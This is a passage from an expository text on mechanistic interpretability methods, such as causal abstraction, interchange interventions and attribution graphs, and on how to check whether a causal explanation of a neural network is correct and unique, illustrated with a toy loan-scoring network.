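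Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that classify how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts the other. The sentences contained combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A BERT-based classifier was right 88.5% of the time, and an LSTM, an older type of network, was right 46.3%. The researchers' hypothesis was that a network first computes how matching phrases, such as "angry baker" and "baker", relate to each other, and then uses these relations to compare the sentences.

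For each phrase and each candidate location, the researchers ran about a million swaps among 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap had the predicted result. These groups were sizeable in BERT for almost every kind of phrase, but much smaller in the LSTM. BERT's success therefore seems to come partly from a structure like the hypothesised one. The match is only partial, and the result may not extend to other sentences, because the search picked the examples for which the swaps worked.

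Probes could decode the relation between the two sentences' objects at nearly every location tested, whether scored by accuracy or selectivity. But swaps changed the answer as predicted at only a few locations, the best of which was in BERT's fourth layer.

### Variables that do not match single neurons

A variable may correspond to several neurons at once. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Two of its neurons compute

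max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both are 0 when the first two objects match, and exactly one is positive when they differ. Together they represent the variable "the first two match", but neither does so alone.

The general condition for a small model H to be an abstraction of a network L is

τ(result of L under intervention i) = result of H under intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the small model's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the small model. Intervening on the network and then translating its activations must give the same result as translating the activations first and then applying the translated intervention to the small model. The small model may leave out neurons and have far fewer arrows than the network, as long as this condition holds.

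In trained networks, even groups of neurons may not match. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers looked for the model of matching pairs in a network trained on that task and found it only after rotating a hidden layer, which means describing the same activations along new directions. We can hide the loan network's variables in the same way by replacing h₁ and h₂ with

p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₂ − h₁

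and computing the score as 1.5p − 0.5q. Every applicant's score stays the same. But moving p from (1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 0) now gives a score of 2.5, and moving q gives 1.5, instead of the predicted 3. The swap works again if we change only (p − q)/2, which equals h₁, and keep (p + q)/2, which equals h₂, as it was. An analyst who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for "job and home". On the other hand, the more freedom an analyst has to choose directions, the less a successful match proves.

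Engineers who can still train the network can also use interchange intervention training. They add swaps to the training examples and take the right answers from the small model, so that the network learns to follow the graph. Like the networks designed for rule extraction, this method can't explain a model that a lender already uses.

### Attribution graphs for language models

Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis in advance, and few people could write one for an arbitrary prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph without one. They worked at Anthropic with a small 18-layer language model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models at the time:

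1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, whereas the transcoder imitates the calculations of the model's MLPs, the layers that process each token separately. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones.
2. For one prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features and add error terms to make up any difference from the original activations. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones.
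3. They draw an arrow from each active feature s to each later feature or logit t, with the strength A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t), where a(s) is the feature's activation and w(s → t) is the weight between the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its input before its threshold.
4. They remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output.
5. They group similar features by hand, name the groups, and test the graph by changing these features in the original model.

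For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), the arrow from h₁ to the score would have a value of 2, and the arrow from h₂ would have a value of 1. For (1, 1, 0), h₁ is inactive and would not appear, so this kind of graph would also miss what a home could add to the score.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "36+59=". In the graph, one path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The final 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would suggest. The graph therefore predicted which path would change better than it predicted the exact answer.

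These experiments set each feature to the negative of its original value, which is a stronger change than removing it. The size of the resulting effect therefore doesn't show what the feature normally contributes.

They also measured how well the graphs and the underlying replacement represent the original model:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the 18-layer model choose the same next token after features replace its MLPs, without error terms? | In 50% of cases |
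| How much does pruning remove? | About 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour |
| Does one feature's influence on another in the graph predict the effect of ablating it? | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Do changes to the replacement and the original have similar effects one layer later? | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |

The 50% comes from fairly hard cases, in which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. With the error terms, the replacement matches the original exactly on its one prompt, but only because those terms add back whatever the replacement gets wrong. As with a surrogate's fidelity, matching outputs don't show that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original.

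A rank correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a useful guide to which features to test, but its effect sizes are less reliable. Differences between the replacement model and the original grow from layer to layer, and the error grows much more in an effect's size than in its direction. To find out how large an effect is, the analyst should use the graph to choose an arrow and then measure the effect in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues likewise treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses.

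Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can show what information moved between tokens but not why. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

Cross-layer features can also make the model's chain of causes look shorter than it is. For a question about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but its structure is wrong if the original model really passes the information along step by step.

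Other researchers can now build such graphs for openly available models with a free library, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025). In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list the approximate MLPs and the need for heavy pruning as limitations. They add that a circuit, the part of a network identified as responsible for a behaviour, typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour, whichever method is used to find it.

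### Using rules, labels and examples as parts

Extracted rules can supply the hypothesis for causal abstraction. In the tree fitted to the loan score, a home adds 2 points only for people with a job, which suggests looking for a variable that records "job and home". The shorter rule "accept if job" would give the analyst no reason to look for that variable.

Labels give the nodes names and suggest where to look for them. The Stanford explainer describes the number of possible alignments between a small model and a large network as astronomical, and reports using probes and attribution scores to find promising ones. A probe for employment on the loan network would shortlist both h₂ and h₃, but an interchange intervention would rule out h₃, because swapping its value between applicants never changes the score. A shortlist of single neurons can miss a variable spread over several, as in the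 example with p and q.

Examples supply the inputs for the swaps. The ideal applicant (1, 1, 1) is a natural source of activations because it makes both h₁ and h₂ active. But both "job and home" and "owns a home" correctly predicted the result of moving its h₁ into (1, 1, 0). Distinguishing these hypotheses required the unemployed homeowner. That applicant scores 0, so a search for high-scoring examples would not return them. A good set of test inputs therefore includes cases for which the competing hypotheses predict different outputs, even if those cases are atypical.

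## Checking whether a causal graph is correct and unique

A causal graph can correctly predict the result of every intervention an analyst tried and still be wrong. It may leave out a cause because another cause compensates when that one is removed, or describe only one of several mechanisms that fit the results equally well. The same method might also produce an equally good graph for a network with random weights, or the interventions may be too few or too weak to reveal the errors.

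### Causes that cover for each other

Ablating h₁ and h₂ for a loan applicant with a job and a home gives these results:

| Neurons set to 0 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | accept |
| h₁ | 1 | accept |
| h₂ | 2 | accept |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | reject |

An analyst who removed one neuron at a time and recorded only the decision would conclude that neither neuron matters. The acceptance is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for it, so removing just one doesn't change the decision. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that methods testing components one at a time systematically miss such causes. In an example Mueller takes from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

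Recording the score instead of the decision solves the problem here, because the two neurons' contributions add up. It would not help if the score were capped at 1, since removing either neuron would then leave the score at 1. Researchers also often turn effect sizes back into yes-or-no answers by dropping components whose effects are below a threshold.

Testing every group of neurons would find all the causes, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Mueller recommends also activating components in cases where they are normally inactive, which takes fewer runs. For an applicant with no job and no home, do(h₁ = 1) raises the score to 2 and do(h₂ = 1) raises it to 1. The lender accepts the applicant either way, so two runs are enough to show that each neuron is sufficient. Removal tests are still needed, because a cause that works only together with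 another would show no effect when activated alone.

According to Mueller, nobody had demonstrated this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. In these models, similar effects from different components usually add up, so removing one component still makes a measurable difference. However, researchers had found components that take over only when another fails.

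*The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit while all other layers keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers can change in response. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

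In the study, ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier study had suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, but this model was trained without it.

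Suppose a middle layer adds 10 to the logit directly but also lowers it by about 7 through its effect on later layers. Ablating the layer would then lower the logit by only about 3. Both the 10 and the 3 are correct, because the 10 is the layer's direct contribution in the intact model and the 3 is the result of removing the layer. A graph with one arrow from the layer to the logit can show only one of these numbers. To show both, it needs a second path through the later layers.

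A complete backup is harder to notice. Suppose we add to the loan network a neuron b = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1 − h₁), with an outgoing weight of 2. This neuron is 0 for every applicant as long as h₁ works normally. If we set h₁ to 0 for someone with a job and a home, b rises to 1 and the score stays at 3. Removing b alone also changes nothing. An analyst can find the pair by keeping h₁ at 0 and testing the other neurons again, but first needs a reason to suspect h₁, such as its direct effect of 2 points.

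### Effects that do not chain

A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive.

The same thing happens in the loan network, where a home raises an employed applicant's score but never changes the decision. Reading the chain home → score → decision as a single effect gives the wrong answer, even though both arrows are correct. Changing the home input and recording the decision directly avoids this error. Mueller advises treating each arrow as a local effect unless the whole effect has to pass through the middle variable and the first variable can set the middle one to any of its values. The home input fails the second condition because it never moves an employed applicant's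 score below 1.

Deleting every component that has no measurable effect on the final output is also a poor solution. An earlier study of Pythia's smallest model found a feature in layer 3 (counting from 0) that helps continue numbered lists. The study's graph kept only features that affected the output, and it showed no arrows into this one. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the target and found a chain of features, from detectors of particular numbers, to detectors of lists of numbers, to detectors of increasing sequences.

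The new graph shows how the model builds the feature, but it is larger and less tidy. For example, it includes features that respond to numbers in academic citations, probably because the test texts contained many citations. Mueller suggests using more varied texts to filter out such accidental features. An analyst who only wants to know how much the output changes can leave out most of these local causes.

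### Several explanations for the same scores

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence leaves no other explanation standing, apart from differences that the analyst has declared unimportant. Two formulas for the loan score show why this is a separate requirement from accuracy:

- **Bonus:** y = x₂ + 2·x₂·x₃. A job is worth 1 point, and having a home as well adds a bonus of 2.
- **Gain:** y = x₂·(1 + 2x₃). A job is worth 1 point, multiplied by a gain that is 3 for homeowners and 1 for everyone else.

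The formulas are algebraically identical, so no query about the inputs can distinguish them. As causal graphs they differ, because the gain depends only on the home, while the bonus depends on both the home and the job. Suppose both graphs align h₂ with the job. The bonus graph aligns h₁ with the bonus, and the gain graph takes h₁ = 1 to mean a gain of 3 and h₁ = 0 to mean a gain of 1. Interventions on single neurons then separate them:

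| Applicant and intervention | Bonus graph predicts | Gain graph predicts | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job but no home, do(h₁ = 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Job and home, do(h₂ = 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No job or home, do(h₁ = 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The bonus graph is correct in every test. The gain graph is correct only in tests where the applicant has a job and there is no intervention on h₂, so carelessly chosen tests could have failed to distinguish the two graphs.

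A poor choice of applicants can have the same result. If we test only applicants who have both a job and a home or neither, h₁ and h₂ are always equal. If we also compare only the lender's decisions, a circuit that keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to 0 reproduces all of them, and so does one that keeps h₂ and sets h₁ to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because each has one neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an equivalent example and resolves it by activating one neuron at a time. If an applicant has neither a job nor a home, do(h₁ = 1) makes the lender accept, which the circuit with only h₂ fails to predict. Setting h₂ to 1 rules out the other circuit in the same way, leaving only the graph with both neurons.

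In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained tiny networks on logic tasks such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both a and b" and "a without b, or b without a".

In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tried two common strategies:

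- **Find the circuit first.** They tested the network's possible sub-networks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic operations, or 45,543 in all.
- **Choose the algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

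As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

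These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and a network with spare neurons will contain many sub-networks that work alone. A circuit also passes their test if it gives the right outputs, even if it doesn't predict what happens when someone changes the rest of the network. The perfect alignments for two different algorithms are more troubling, because they passed a causal test.

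It is not clear that larger networks avoid this problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that small networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

If several explanations survive, whether that is a problem depends on the question. If they all predict that losing a job lowers an applicant's score by 3 points, the applicant can rely on that number. But if the question is which neurons carry the effect, and the explanations identify different ones, the answer should include all of them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a graph can also match a network exactly under corresponding interventions without showing where the network represents each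 variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter definition, requires each variable in the graph to have a separate group of neurons.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way, without choosing an explanation for either. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its known circuit. Two models get a high score, up to 1, if a model's activations are at least as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants. On a toy task, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting-based solutions and 0.01 between sorting-based and counting-based solutions. A high score could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it doesn't measure effect sizes.

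### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Finding "job and home" in the rewritten loan network with p and q required combining neurons. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on how neurons can be combined, then under fairly weak assumptions, some alignment map will match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

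The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that suitable activations can produce any output. A complicated enough map can then produce a perfect match by carrying out the algorithm itself, like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, finds the value the algorithm's variable should have, and converts each swap into activations that give the output the algorithm predicts.

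Sutter and colleagues showed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although the models had learned nothing. Similar maps aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

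A natural solution is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise if the maps must be linear, so that each variable corresponds to a fixed set of directions in the activations. They also found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. A match can therefore still be informative if the map is simple.

Using a linear map is a substantial assumption, however, because the search could miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They also cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. Linear maps therefore seem a sensible default, but failing to find a variable with them does not prove that it is absent.

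The loan network's hidden layer violates the theorem's first assumption. Among unemployed applicants who match on car ownership, those with and without a home produce the same hidden activations. No map from these activations, however complicated, can recover a gain that depends on having a home, so the gain graph cannot hold for this layer.

### Comparison with random networks

If a method finds an equally good explanation in a network with random weights, its success on the trained network is weak evidence that training produced the mechanism. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses tested a great many regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

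The revised version of the paper turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The analyst applies the whole method to the trained network and to B random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to meet the usual 5% significance threshold. The analyst has to repeat every step of the search on each random network, including the choice of neurons and directions. Otherwise the comparison unfairly favors the trained network.

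The paper tried the test on probes with 100 random networks:

| Property and model | Result on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | The final layers clearly beat networks that kept the word embeddings but had random layers |

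The word embeddings can supply much of the information, so it may be present even when the comparison fails. For places, a linear probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. If we compared the trained model with guessing, we would credit the later layers with information that came from the embeddings.

An analyst can randomise the whole model, randomise a single block of layers to test whether that block matters for the finding, or use a checkpoint from early in training. For a causal graph, the test could use interchange intervention accuracy as its score. The perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained on random models would then show that such scores are not evidence for the graph when the maps are unrestricted.

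Beating random networks still does not make an explanation unique. Among applicants who have both a job and a home or neither, the circuits with only h₁ and only h₂ are both perfect, and both would beat most random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of this ambiguity:

- **Underspecification.** Several predictive models fit the same data, as the car rule and the job rule would if every applicant's car and job inputs matched. This mainly affects probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders. The paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple probes.
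- **Overdetermination.** The network itself contains several sufficient paths, as the loan network does through h₁ and h₂. This mainly affects ablations, circuits and interchange interventions. The remedy is to try more varied interventions.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not resolve the underspecification in the loan example, because "accept if car" and "accept if job" are equally simple. The analyst can change the inputs, so an intervention is the better remedy there too. Where ambiguity remains, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, along with the uncertainty of their scores.

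### How certain is the score?

An interchange intervention accuracy of 95% may come from 20 swaps or 20,000. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, calculates margins of error for such scores. The analyst first states which inputs and interventions the score averages over, then samples from them at random.

For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives a 95% margin of

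√(ln 40 / 2n)

where n is the number of tests. With 2,000 tests, the margin is about 0.03. This is valid only if the analyst fixes the number of tests in advance. In practice, people watch the score and may stop when it looks good. A simple bound that remains valid however often they look has a margin of about 0.07 after 2,000 tests. A more elaborate bound, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduced the margin to about 0.005 in the paper's experiments on GPT-2.

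The paper also measured how strongly a score depends on the interventions. It compressed one layer of a digit classifier from 512 neurons to 256 in several ways. It then replaced some of the remaining activations with those from another image, made the corresponding replacements in the original network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

| Compression method | Agreement when each neuron has a 10% chance of being swapped | Agreement with a 50% chance |
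|---|---|---|
| Removing the neurons that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging neurons with learned linear formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With mild swaps, 64 tests were enough to certify that the best method agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, but no method came close to 90% when the swaps were strong. Reporting "99% fidelity" without stating how strong the intervention was would therefore be seriously misleading.

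The paper evaluated circuits in GPT-2 small for the same name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues used. It altered each prompt, then restored the circuit's activations from the original run and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. A circuit of 3 attention heads (parallel units within attention layers) restored 96.4% on average, and a circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2%. These precise scores don't show which circuit better describes the mechanism. The paper says that it improves the estimate of a chosen score and does not establish that the explanation has the right causal structure.

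### Testing the scores on known systems

A precise score is of little use if wrong explanations also do well on it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. The systems include a gas of individual particles, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502, a simple computer processor. The paper pairs each detailed simulation with a correct high-level model, such as the ideal gas law, and with deliberately broken versions of that model.

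Scores based on matching outputs, shared information or sensitivity to inputs did not reliably separate the correct explanations from the broken ones. Causal scores did better, but they varied too. In six further tests, the broken explanation either matched the correct one on ordinary data or failed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the broken explanation in only two of the six, partly because it checks only the final output and can miss an error in an intermediate variable.

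The researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six broken explanations. It runs matching interventions on the detailed system and the high-level model, translates the system's result into the model's variables, and averages the differences. It also disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out, since the explanation implies that they have no effect. Without this step, the measure missed two of the six.

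Suppose an analyst of the loan network tests the graph "score = h₂" only on applicants without a home. For these people h₁ is always 0, so the graph correctly predicts every score and the effect of every swap of h₂. The extra step of setting the omitted neuron h₁ to 1 raises the score by 2 points, whereas the graph predicts no change. The graph is still a good summary for applicants without a home, but it is wrong for the network as a whole.

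For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish the correct explanation from a broken one. Rarer errors take more interventions to find. If a graph is wrong for a share s of the interventions, the chance of missing the error in n random interventions is (1 − s)ⁿ. The label "owns a home" for h₁ leads to a wrong prediction in 4 of the 16 possible swaps, so 11 random swaps have a better than 95% chance of exposing it. An error that affects 1% of interventions takes about 300 to expose with the same probability.

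Someone has to supply the graph and alignment that the causal abstraction error evaluates, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived alignment could still pass. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and a compiler set its weights from a program, so the results do not show how well the measure works on networks trained on data.
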